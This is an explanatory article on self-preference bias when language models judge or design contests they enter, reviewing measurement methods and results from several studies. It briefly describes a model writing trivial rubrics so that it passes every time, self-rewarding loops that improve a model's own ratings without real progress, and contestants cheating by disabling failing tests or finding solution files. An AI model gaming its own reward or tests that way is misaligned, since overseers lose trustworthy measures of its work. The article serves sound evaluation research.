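# Self-preference bias when AI models judge or design contests they compete in

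## What does it mean for a model to judge or design a contest it has entered?

Large language models generate text in reply to prompts, and developers now also use them to grade text. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, defines "LLM-as-a-judge" as the use of language models instead of people to grade evaluations. The model that does the grading is the *judge*, and a model whose output it grades is a *contestant*. The *designer* writes the questions, the marking criteria and the rules of the contest, and may be a person, a company or another model. One model, or one company's models, often fill two of these roles at once.

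To use a model as a judge, the designer writes a prompt containing the original question, the answer to grade and some instructions. The model generates a reply, and an ordinary program extracts the verdict from it. The model does not need to be modified, so the same network can answer a question and grade answers to it.

Developers use models as judges because many chatbot requests have no answer that a program could check. A program can confirm that code passes its tests, for example, but not that a travel blog post is engaging. Older automatic measures count how far an answer overlaps with a reference text, which is little help when many different answers would be acceptable. Human graders can judge such answers, but they are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) proposed using strong models instead, since they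 can grade at scale and explain their verdicts.

Excluding ties, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. Agreement ranged from about 70% for closely matched contestants to nearly 100% for lopsided pairs, so the judge was least dependable in close contests, where a small bias could change the order. Human graders presumably disagree more in those contests too. NAAIMES still advises evaluators to check a model judge against human verdicts on a representative sample.

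### Three ways to ask for a verdict

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a runny yolk, and wants one sentence. A contestant answers: "Boil it for six minutes and then cool it in cold water." A designer can put that answer to a judge in three formats. (The verdicts below are invented.)

In a *pairwise comparison*, the judge sees the question and two answers, and names the better one or declares a tie. If the rival answer recommends ten minutes, which gives a hard yolk, the judge should pick the six-minute answer. The verdict ranks the two answers but doesn't measure how good the winner is. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 45 with ten contestants to 4,950 with a hundred.

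With a *single numerical score*, the judge rates the six-minute answer on its own, say 8 out of 10. This takes less work, but the 8 has no fixed meaning, and another judge might give the same answer a 7. Zheng and colleagues also point out that such scores may miss small differences between two answers that a direct comparison would catch.

A *rubric* is a list of criteria that the judge marks separately as met or not met. For the egg, the designer might ask whether the answer gives a time between five and seven minutes (met), whether it is one sentence long (met), and whether it says to start with boiling water (not met). The answer scores two out of three. Some organisations, including NAAIMES, use "rubric" for a scale of graded levels instead. The yes-or-no version has spread fast. HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots, has 48,562 distinct criteria for 5,000 conversations, according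 to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026). This version is appealing because it needs neither an opponent nor a numerical scale, but that doesn't make the judge impartial.

### Position bias

In pairwise comparisons, judges tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, usually the first, regardless of who wrote it. To measure this, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers. They showed each pair to three judges, then swapped the order and asked again. A judge with no position bias would reach the same verdict both times.

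| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured whichever came first | Favoured whichever came second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

The small remainder is replies in the wrong format. The test was hard because even people sometimes could not tell the paired answers apart. Part of what looked like position bias in Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, was a bias toward the label "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants, Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 11.2% of cases, down from 75.0%.

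The usual remedy is to run every comparison in both orders. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the same answer won both times, and otherwise recorded a tie. Pombal and colleagues were slightly less strict. If one run had a winner and the other was a tie, they kept the winner, but if the two runs had different winners, they recorded a tie. Another option, which needs only one run per comparison, is to assign positions at random so that the effect of position averages out over many comparisons.

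The order of answers matters when a judge has its own entry in the contest. If that entry always came first, the judge's preference for first answers would look the same as a preference for its own work. Swapping the order distinguishes the two, but it doesn't remove a real preference for the judge's own text, which would show up in both orders.

### Where an entrant can influence the result

Self-preference can most obviously enter a contest through the verdict. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets out the rules of a widely read independent leaderboard. In one of its tests, GDPval-AA, two models each produce files for the same professional task, and a judge picks the better submission without seeing which model made it. The judge comes from a panel of three models, one each from OpenAI (GPT), Google (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude), and all three companies have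 models in the rankings. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes an earlier version of the test in which Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 took the top two places in that version, so supplying the only judge does not guarantee a company the win.

Models also pass verdicts on themselves during training, where no leaderboard is involved. In a typical loop the model makes several attempts at a task, a judge scores them, and the training step makes the better-scored kind of attempt more likely next time. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) traces a line of such methods, from AI feedback that supplements human ratings to "self-rewarding" models that generate their own training rewards and "meta-rewarding" ones that judge their own judgments. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*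 (2026) the judge is a frozen copy of the model as it was before training. It compares the attempts two at a time on a single criterion, and the reward for attempt *i* out of *G* is the share of the others that it beats:

reward(*i*) = (number of other attempts that *i* beats) / (*G* − 1)

An attempt that beats five of seven others earns 5/7, or about 0.71. All the attempts come from the same model, so the judge can't favour one merely for being its own. But with each update, it can pull the model towards whatever the frozen copy rates highly. Pombal and colleagues warn of this feedback loop, in which a model improves by its own ratings without getting better at the task.

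Developers accept that risk partly because self-judging is inexpensive and seems to work. *Grad2Reward* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, learned nearly as much when it judged itself as when much larger outside models judged it, on four benchmarks. According to the technical notes *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek also had its large V4 model act as its own reward judge on tasks that are hard to verify.

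A model that doesn't judge a contest it has entered can still write the criteria. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with an outside model that researches each question and writes a rubric for it. The model in training then writes the rubrics that determine its own reward, and the updated model writes the next batch. In the egg example, a model could make "mentions an egg" its only criterion and pass every time. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) warns of such trivial criteria. It rewards a model partly for satisfying a rubric the model wrote and partly for satisfying a separate "golden" rubric.

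Whoever writes a contest's questions decides which abilities count. The GDPval-AA leaderboard ranks OpenAI's models against their rivals using tasks from GDPval, a dataset OpenAI published that covers 44 occupations. The choice of tasks can matter even if OpenAI didn't mean to help itself, because a company tends to test for things it has thought about. A language model can also write the tasks, which makes it a *question-setter*.

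The remaining design choices are the scoring rule and the format, which turn verdicts into a ranking. In GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long documents, Artificial Analysis gives an answer credit in the headline score only if it meets every criterion, and reports the average share of criteria met as a secondary figure. A contestant that meets nine out of ten criteria on every task would score zero on the headline measure and 90% on the secondary one. A rival that meets all ten on half the tasks and none on the rest would score 50% on both, so the designer's choice of headline measure would decide which of the two wins.

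A contest's format can have a similar effect, less visibly. According to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), the benchmark Arena-Hard had GPT-4 compare each contestant's answer with a baseline answer from a different version of GPT-4, so the judge and the baseline came from the same model line. Its designers found that it still matched human votes better than other common automated tests. In CIP's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, a set of haiku was rated from wins and losses, as chess players are, and their order shifted markedly when the testers changed only the wording of the comparison prompt.

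### Self-preference, family preference and cheating

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than a stated baseline warrants. The baseline might be the verdict of human graders, of a program that can check the answer, or of a panel of other judges. The baseline is needed because a judge that ranks itself first may be the best contestant. *Family preference* is the same tendency towards other models from the judge's developer or model line, as when Google's Gemma 3 27B overrates the smaller Gemma 3 12B. *Play Favorites* (2025) found both in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Artificial Analysis checked the three judges on its legal benchmark for favouritism towards their own families and found very little, though it still averages their verdicts.

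A current leaderboard shows why the definition requires a baseline. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in first place on GDP.pdf with 33.2% and its GPT-5.6 Sol in second with 28.2%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 26.2%. According to the methodology published by November, the judge for that test is another OpenAI model. This ranking doesn't establish bias, because OpenAI's models may just be better at long documents, and the judge grades one criterion at a time without learning who wrote the answer.

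Neither kind of preference is cheating in the ordinary sense. NAAIMES lists ways a contestant can cheat to get a score without doing the task: searching for the benchmark's answers online, disabling a test that fails, or finding a solution file left in the testing environment. Self-preference is a bias in the judge, which can follow its instructions exactly, with the names removed, and still favour text like its own. Lopsided verdicts don't show whether a model would ever tilt a contest on purpose.

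Other biases can produce the same skewed verdicts. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports guidance from Google that lists overrating one's own or related models alongside sensitivity to answer order and a preference for longer answers. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by restating the items of a list without adding anything. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded versions 91.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4. A judge that prefers longer answers and also writes them will favour its own work, regardless of who is named as the author.

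### The 2023 figures

The same 2023 study drew attention to self-preference, which Zheng and colleagues called "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology. Using six models' answers to 80 two-part questions, they compared each model's win rate under model judges with its win rate under human judges. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than the human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself.

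Zheng and colleagues concluded that they could not determine whether models prefer their own work, though people often cite those numbers as proof that they do. The judges also favoured some other models, the data were limited, and the differences were small. Ideally, one would rewrite an answer in another model's style and see whether the judge's verdict changed, but the researchers noted that it is difficult to change an answer's style without also making it better or worse.

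## How can bias be told apart from a deserved preference?

The simplest measure of self-preference is the *raw self-vote*, the share of comparisons in which a judge picks its own answer. It has no baseline, so it can't show whether a high self-vote reflects bias or better answers.

Zhi-Yuan Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had models answer open-ended requests and then compare their own answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. (The number before the "B" is a model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network.) QwQ-32B, from Alibaba's Qwen family, preferred its own answers in 93.0% of comparisons, and a panel of three outside models preferred them in 92.4%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B preferred its own answers in 53.8% of comparisons, and the panel preferred them in 49.0%. So QwQ-32B overrated itself by only 0.6 percentage points,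 while the DeepSeek model overrated itself by 4.8, even though it chose its own answers far less often.

How often a judge votes for itself also depends on its opponent. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Wei-Lin Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own solutions to maths problems 86.4% of the time against the small Mistral-7B, but 15.8% of the time against GPT-4o. An organiser could raise or lower a judge's rate of voting for itself just by changing its opponents.

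### Subtracting the win rate

The obvious repair is to subtract the share of comparisons that the judge's answers deserved to win:

Bias = self-vote − Acc

Here *Acc* is the judge's win rate according to a reference verdict, which the researchers treat as correct. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues call the result the DBG score, for the difference between the biased judge and a "gold" one. Their gold verdict combined the votes of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They sampled 500 items each from AlpacaEval (general requests), TruthfulQA (questions that test truthfulness) and a German-to-English translation set. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders.

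Subtracting the panel's win rate from the one a model gives itself can reverse a conclusion. Qwen2.5-72B gave itself a 52.3% win rate against Llama-3.1-70B, while the panel gave it 54.5%, so Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own answers. Comparing its figure only with the 50.0% that Llama-3.1-70B gave it on the same answers would have suggested mild self-preference.

Small models had much higher DBG scores than large ones. Against Llama-3.1-70B, the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 overrated itself by 41.7 points and the 14-billion version by 2.1. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues therefore recommend large judges.

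All of this relies on the panel being right. The researchers argue that each member's bias is small, or that the biases point in different directions and cancel out. To check, they asked people to compare two Llama models' answers to 100 requests. People gave the larger model a 63% win rate and the panel gave it 66%. But the panel and the people agreed on only 74 of the 100 individual requests, so most of their disagreements must have cancelled in the total. That is good enough for estimating an overall win rate, but more worrying for the more refined methods, which sort individual cases by who deserved to win.

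Researchers can also avoid the subtraction by choosing pairs of equally good answers or, for rubrics, by counting how often a judge wrongly marks a criterion as met.

### When the judge gives scores

Subtraction works badly when a judge gives scores instead of votes, because some judges are lenient with everyone. If a judge gives its own answers 4 out of 5 on average and human graders give them 3, the judge might be adding a point to every contestant's score, not just its own.

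*Play Favorites* deals with this by fitting a regression, a formula that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a score:

judge's score = α + δ + β × (human score) + γ × (own answer) + λ × (same family) + η + error

The constant α is common to all judges, and δ is this judge's leniency. The slope β measures how closely the judge's scores follow the human ones. "Own answer" equals 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so γ is the self-preference. Similarly, λ is the family preference, which applies only to answers from other models in the judge's family. The constant η adjusts for the quality being assessed, such as helpfulness or conciseness. Suppose β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. If human graders give 0.5 to both the judge's answer and another model's, the judge will give 0.65 to its own answer and 0.40 to the other.

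The researchers, at Amazon Web Services, had nine models each answer 596 prompts. Three trained people rated each answer on six qualities, and the same nine models served as judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo, like GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, favoured its own answers after the adjustment. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B rated itself lower than the human scores warranted. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't. These effects were small, but most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were only 0.02 apart, about the size of the self-preference, so the bias could decide which of them ranks higher.

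The regression assumes that judges' tastes differ from people's only in favouritism. If a judge likes long answers more than people do, γ could include that difference too. Adding a term for length barely changed the estimates, so length at least doesn't explain them. The human scores are a bigger weakness. All three raters agreed 81% of the time, but mostly because nearly every answer got high marks. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement averaged 0.28. If raters miss a real difference in quality, the regression can count it as bias.

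### Splitting the difference in two

A single bias figure combines two kinds of error. A judge can vote for its own answer when it is worse, or against its own answer when it is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate them by sorting the comparisons according to the reference verdict. *LSP*, short for legitimate self-preference, is the judge's average vote for its own answer where that answer is better. *ILSP*, the illegitimate kind, is its average vote for its own answer where that answer is worse. ILSP is the judge's *unearned preference*. The self-vote is the weighted average of the two:

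self-vote = Acc × LSP + (1 − Acc) × ILSP

Subtracting Acc and rearranging gives

Bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

The first term is credit that the judge's answers didn't earn, and the second is merit that the judge failed to recognise.

For example, in 100 comparisons with Acc = 0.6, LSP = 0.9 and ILSP = 0.4, the judge has the better answer in 60 and votes for itself in 54 of them. It has the worse answer in the other 40 and votes for itself in 16 of those. The self-vote is 70 out of 100, or 0.70, and the bias is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. The formula gives the same result: 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10.

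The errors can also cancel. With LSP = 0.8 and ILSP = 0.3, the judge wrongly votes for itself 12 times and wrongly votes against itself 12 times, so its bias is zero even though it got 24 comparisons wrong.

Suppose a judge ignores the answers and flips a coin. Its LSP and ILSP are both 0.5, so the formula reduces to 0.5 − Acc. If the judge's own answers deserve to win 10% of the time, it will seem to overrate itself by 40 points, even though it has no preference. This probably explains much of the 41.7-point score of the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which must have lost nearly every comparison with a model 140 times its size.

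### Tasks with checkable answers

Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues measured deserved and undeserved self-preference on tasks whose answers a program could check. They used 500 maths problems (MATH500), 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and a set of programming tasks (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents, and could declare a tie. To separate deserved from undeserved votes, the researchers kept only the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

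Models that solved more tasks were also better judges, with a correlation of 0.80 for maths, 0.71 for facts and 0.90 for code. Most self-votes by strong models were deserved. When Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own answer in these maths pairs, that answer was the correct one 97.3% of the time.

That last figure is weak evidence that the model judges fairly. If a model's answer is the correct one in 95% of the pairs, and it votes for itself every time without reading anything, 95% of its self-votes will still be deserved. Testing whether a strong model can judge fairly requires looking at the cases where its own answer was wrong.

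Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answer to a correct one 86.2% of the time in maths, 73.5% in facts and 62.7% in code. The much smaller Llama-3.2-3B did so 32.7%, 30.1% and 44.4% of the time. The researchers concluded that stronger models make fewer mistakes but favour their own answers more when they do make one.

However, the 86.2% is based on few cases, because Qwen2.5-72B rarely failed a maths problem that an opponent solved. It is also an average that weights all seven opponents equally, regardless of how many cases each contributed. The rate was 100% against five opponents, but 53.3% against GPT-4o and 50.0% against Mistral Small. Those two were probably the strongest opponents and so probably supplied most of the cases.

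A model that can't solve a problem will often be bad at judging solutions to it. It might accept its own wrong answer because it has trouble seeing the error, and it might accept the same error from anyone else.

### Substituting another model's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues designed the *evaluator quality baseline* to test this. Suppose a judge answered the question about a runny egg with "ten minutes", which is wrong, while a rival answered "six minutes". When asked to pick the better answer, the judge assigns a 60% probability to the label of its own. The researchers then replace the judge's answer with a wrong answer from a third model, keep the rival's answer, and ask again. If the judge also assigns 60% to the replacement, authorship made no difference. If it assigns 45%, it favored its own answer by 15 percentage points.

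For each question *x*, the surplus is

Δs(*x*) = s(own answer against rival) − s(stand-in against rival)

where *s* is the judge's vote for the first answer named. If several models also failed the question, the researchers average the votes for their answers. They calculate Δs for every question where the judge's own answer was the worse one, and then run a paired t-test to see whether the average is above zero:

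t = mean of Δs / √(variance of Δs / N)

*N* is the number of questions. With a mean surplus of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.25, 25 questions give t = 2.0, which is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, while nine questions give only t = 1.2, which is not. The test is paired because both votes concern the same question and the same rival answer, so a question that is hard to judge affects both.

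The researchers applied this to four earlier studies:

- Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues' work on maths, facts and code
- Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues' work on general requests, truthfulness and translation, with the original answers and panel verdicts
- a 2024 study of news summaries by Panickssery and colleagues, with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as judges and the newer GPT-5.2 supplying the reference verdict
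- a 2025 study of reading comprehension by Mahbub and Feng

Together these gave 37,448 comparisons and 54 combinations of a judge and a dataset. The table shows seven of these combinations. Its third column was calculated by subtracting published figures.

| Judge and dataset | Vote for own losing answer | Vote for stand-in | Surplus (points) | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general requests | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 | 1,476 |
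| Qwen2.5-32B, general requests | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 | 873 |
| Gemma-2-9B, general requests | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 | 324 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 | 129 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, facts | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 | 58 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 | 59 |

The smallest Qwen2.5 model did behave like a coin toss, giving about half its vote to any losing answer. Among the eight judges of general requests, it had the highest unearned preference before the correction and no surplus after it. Qwen2.5-32B went from the lowest unearned preference to the second-highest surplus. An organiser who used the uncorrected figures to avoid favouritism would therefore have rejected the smallest model and chosen Qwen2.5-32B, which had the larger surplus. The smallest model would still be useless as a judge, but its errors help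 every weak contestant equally.

### How much bias survives

The surplus was statistically significant in 28 of the 54 combinations. If no judge favoured itself, chance would produce two or three significant results. All six combinations for truthfulness and translation were significant, as were five of eight for general requests, seven of 11 for facts and seven of 11 for code. Only two of 11 were significant for maths, one of three for reading comprehension and none of four for news summaries. A non-significant result isn't always evidence of fairness. Qwen2.5-7B had a surplus of 9.4 points in maths but narrowly missed significance with only 29 cases.

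*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* is best known for the figure 89.6%, which its published versions describe in conflicting ways. According to the full text, the judge's uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference. The lay summary on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, states that true self-preference is absent in 89.6% of reported instances, which can't be right if about half the combinations still show a significant surplus. The abstract on the same website applies the figure to the findings that remain significant.

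The full results list the percentage by which the correction lowers the unearned preference for each combination. For Qwen2.5-72B in maths, the preference falls from 54.1 to 20.0, a 63% reduction. The headline figure comes from averaging these percentages. Their plain average over the 50 combinations other than news summaries is 89.5%, which matches the headline figure apart from rounding. Including the news summaries raises the average to 93.5%.

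The correction subtracts the stand-in's vote, so the percentage is that vote divided by the judge's vote for its own answer. The 89.6% means that judges gave other models' losing answers, on average, about nine-tenths of the vote they gave their own. It is not a share of cases, judges or studies. Combinations in which the stand-in got more votes than the judge's own answer count as more than 100% and raise the average. If those counted as exactly 100%, the average would be about 85%.

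Over the same 50 combinations, judges gave an average vote of 38.8% to their own losing answers and 34.0% to the stand-ins, a difference of 4.8 percentage points. Most of what the earlier studies counted as unearned preference was ordinary bad judging. The remaining preference is small on average but reaches 20 points or more for a few judges.

Roytburg and colleagues also used the baseline to recheck a proposed remedy. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues had found that judges voted for their own wrong answers less often if they wrote out their reasoning before the verdict. For Qwen2.5-7B in maths, the rate fell from 56.9% to 19.3%. But in the recheck, that judge's surplus with written reasoning rose from 9.4 points to 18.9 in maths and fell from 6.6 to 0.9 in code. Reasoning may make a judge more accurate without reliably making it less biased.

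Another analysis in the paper is less convincing. The researchers calculated the entropy of each vote, a measure of uncertainty that is highest for a 50:50 split and zero for a certain verdict. Judges that were uncertain about their own losing answers tended to be equally uncertain about the stand-ins, which the researchers take as evidence against favouritism. But entropy ignores the direction of a vote. A judge that gave its own wrong answer 70% in one vote and the stand-in 30% in another would have the same entropy both times, despite a 40-point surplus for its own answer.

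### Can a stand-in hide real bias?

If a judge favours its whole family, a stand-in from that family will benefit too, and subtracting its vote will remove some real bias. When the researchers repeated the analysis without stand-ins from the judge's own provider, the average surplus rose from about 2.0 points to 2.3, so related stand-ins seem to hide only a little bias. However, this check mostly involved Llama, Qwen and Gemma judges. *Play Favorites* found family preference in GPT and Claude judges but none in Llama. The replication used no GPT stand-ins for its GPT judges and included no Claude judges. Related stand-ins could hide more bias if both they and the judge were Claude models.

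A stand-in can also be a poor match in quality, because it only has to lose to the same rival, whether narrowly or badly. In the study, judges and their stand-ins had similar win rates overall, with a correlation of 0.85. Any mismatch, though, would distort the surplus in a direction that depends on the judge's strength. When a weak judge fails a question, many of the stand-ins will come from stronger models, whose wrong answers may be more persuasive, and the surplus will be too low. For the strongest judges, the stand-ins will come from weaker models, and the surplus will be too high. This could make large models appear to favour themselves more than small ones do.

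One of the paper's robustness checks partly supports this. When the researchers kept only stand-ins from the two models closest to the judge in accuracy, the surplus on maths, facts and code combined fell from 12.8 points to 7.9 for Qwen2.5-72B, from 11.6 to 3.9 for Qwen2.5-32B, and from 4.4 to 2.1 for Llama-3.3-70B.

A judge may also seem to favour its own text when it is only sticking to its own conclusion. If it believes that the answer to a multiple-choice question is C, it will probably vote for any response that picked C, regardless of who wrote it. A stand-in that wrongly picked D doesn't get that advantage. So the researchers also tried keeping only stand-ins that had made the same error as the judge. Qwen2.5-72B's surplus fell to 7.9 points again, while Llama-3.3-70B's rose to 13.5.

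The paper describes its results as consistent across these choices of stand-ins, with only two judges changing sign. But in its figures, four of the 11 judges had a positive surplus under one choice and a negative, though mostly small, surplus under another. Only Qwen2.5-72B had a surplus of at least two standard errors under all three choices. The evidence that some strong judges favour themselves is fairly good, but the size of the effect for any one judge depends a lot on the choice of stand-in.

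### When the panel shares the judge's tastes

A panel of models can also hide or exaggerate bias. Suppose people would give a judge's answers a 50% win rate and the judge gives them 60%, so its true bias is 10 points. If the panel favors the same style and gives those answers 56%, the bias measured against the panel is only 4 points. A panel with the opposite preference might give them 45%, which would raise the measured bias to 15 points.

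Shared taste can also affect the stand-in test. A panel that likes the judge's style will count only the judge's really bad answers as losses, but will count some decent answers by other models as losses. The stand-ins will then be better than the answers they replace, and the surplus will be too low. This may have happened with the news summaries, where GPT-5.2 decided whether GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had lost, and the stand-ins came from Llama, DeepSeek and Hermes models. The surpluses ranged from −17.8 to −22.8 points, lower than anywhere else in the study. Many of the stand-ins also came from models newer than the judges, so they may simply have been better summaries.

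Roytburg and colleagues found that the members of the panel, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, agreed with one another well above chance, scoring between 0.60 and 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This is some reassurance, but it can't rule out a shared bias, because models with the same preferences would also agree. *Play Favorites* provides better evidence. It replaced its human scores with scores from models outside the family under study and got similar estimates, with GPT and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judges still favouring themselves.

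Shared taste also can't explain the results in maths, facts and code, where a program decided which answer was correct. Sixteen of the 33 combinations in these areas kept a significant surplus, and ten of those involved Qwen2.5 judges.

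## How strongly do current models favour their own answers?

Roytburg and colleagues' correction left an average surplus of about five points, but most of their judges date from 2023 and 2024. Studies published in 2026 include newer judges and use other baselines. Their results differ in the size and even the direction of self-preference.

### Pairs of equally good answers

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured self-preference on pairs of equally good answers. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10 on five qualities, including accuracy and clarity. Two answers to the same request counted as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 points. The scoring cost $77.81, compared with an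 estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human graders.

Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included its own answer, in both orders. The researchers counted a vote for itself only if it chose its own answer both times. Judges that often change their verdict with the order will have few such votes, so the researchers subtracted a baseline from pairs written by two other models. They designated one of those two answers as the target and counted how often the judge chose it both times:

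bias = (share of pairs where the judge picks its own answer twice) − (share of other models' pairs where it picks the target twice)

LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer twice in 74.1% of pairs and the target in 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 points. If it is equally consistent in both kinds of pair, and a split verdict counts as half a win, it gives itself a win rate of about 81% when the rate should be 50%.

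The table shows eight of the 20 judges. The last column comes from a separate test with 100 pairs in which one answer had scored at least 2.5 points higher than the other. Small discrepancies are due to rounding.

| Judge | Chose own answer twice | Baseline | Bias (points) | Correct on lopsided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 | 82% |
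| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 | 81% |
| Qwen3-235B | 50.4% | 41.5% | +9.0 | 86% |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 | 82% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 | 84% |

Eight of the 20 judges significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly disfavoured them, and three did neither. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavoured its own answers most strongly, followed by Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B and Llama 3.3-70B.

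Many of the models that judged accurately were still biased. Thirteen models chose the better answer in at least 80% of the lopsided pairs. Of these, six favoured their own answers by more than eight points, four disfavoured them by more than eight, and three fell in between. Yang and colleagues call the first six "Machiavellian", which suggests a strategy that can't be inferred from the models' votes. They also write that stronger models often have larger biases, but across all 20 models the correlation between accuracy on the lopsided pairs and bias, calculated from the published figures, is only about 0.17.

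Some of the low scores on lopsided pairs are suspicious. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, both capable reasoning models, scored at about chance, possibly because they had to reply with a single letter.

### What the equal pairs leave in

In some of the pairs counted as equal, one answer must have been better than the other. GPT-5-Chat's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.54 points, over twice the cut-off for calling two answers equal. Three human experts also sorted 1,000 answers into groups of similar quality, and their grouping matched the automatic one for 79.8% of pairs, which is respectable given that the researchers had chosen close cases for this check.

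A bigger problem is that subtracting the baseline probably doesn't remove a judge's general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, although the researchers argue that it does. By their definition, each pair of other models' answers can enter the baseline twice, once with each answer as the target, so a judge that always picks the longer answer will pick the target half the time. If its own answers are usually longer, it will pick those nearly every time, and the difference will look like self-preference. A judge that prefers long answers but writes short ones will seem biased against its own.

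Averaging over the judges mostly avoids this problem. If all 20 favour long answers, the figures will be higher for models that write long answers and lower for those that write short ones, and these differences should roughly cancel. The average bias of the 20 judges is only about +1.6 points.

Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias in four of the judges that favoured themselves. Each judge picked the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of the five choices decided the verdict. The bias fell by 31.5% on average across the four judges, but by 69.9% for LongCat and by less than a fifth on average for the other three. Asking the judges to write out their reasoning before the verdict sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

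### Subtracting people and other judges

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) accounted for shared tastes more directly in *PRIMEAPE*. Their benchmark has 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, and people compared each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The researchers calculated how much more a judge favoured a related model's answers than people did, then subtracted the same excess for six unrelated judges.

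Suppose people give GPT-4o-mini's answers a 50% win rate, GPT-4o-mini gives them 62%, and the unrelated judges give them 55%. GPT-4o-mini's figure is 12 points higher than people's, and the unrelated judges' figure is 5 points higher. Subtracting the 5 from the 12 removes any taste that all the judges share and leaves 7 points.

| Judge | Author of the answers | Remaining preference (points) | 95% interval |
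|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | itself | +10.0 | +8.4 to +11.5 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | itself | −3.2 | −5.6 to −1.1 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4-0613 | +11.0 | +8.8 to +13.4 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini | +5.3 | +3.9 to +6.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4-0613 | −7.0 | −8.7 to −5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +7.6 | +5.3 to +10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3 Opus | +6.3 | +5.0 to +7.7 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | Llama 3-70B | +5.3 | +3.7 to +7.0 |
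| Llama 3.1-70B | Llama 3-70B | +6.2 | +4.5 to +8.0 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | Llama 3.3-70B | −1.3 | −4.1 to +1.2 |
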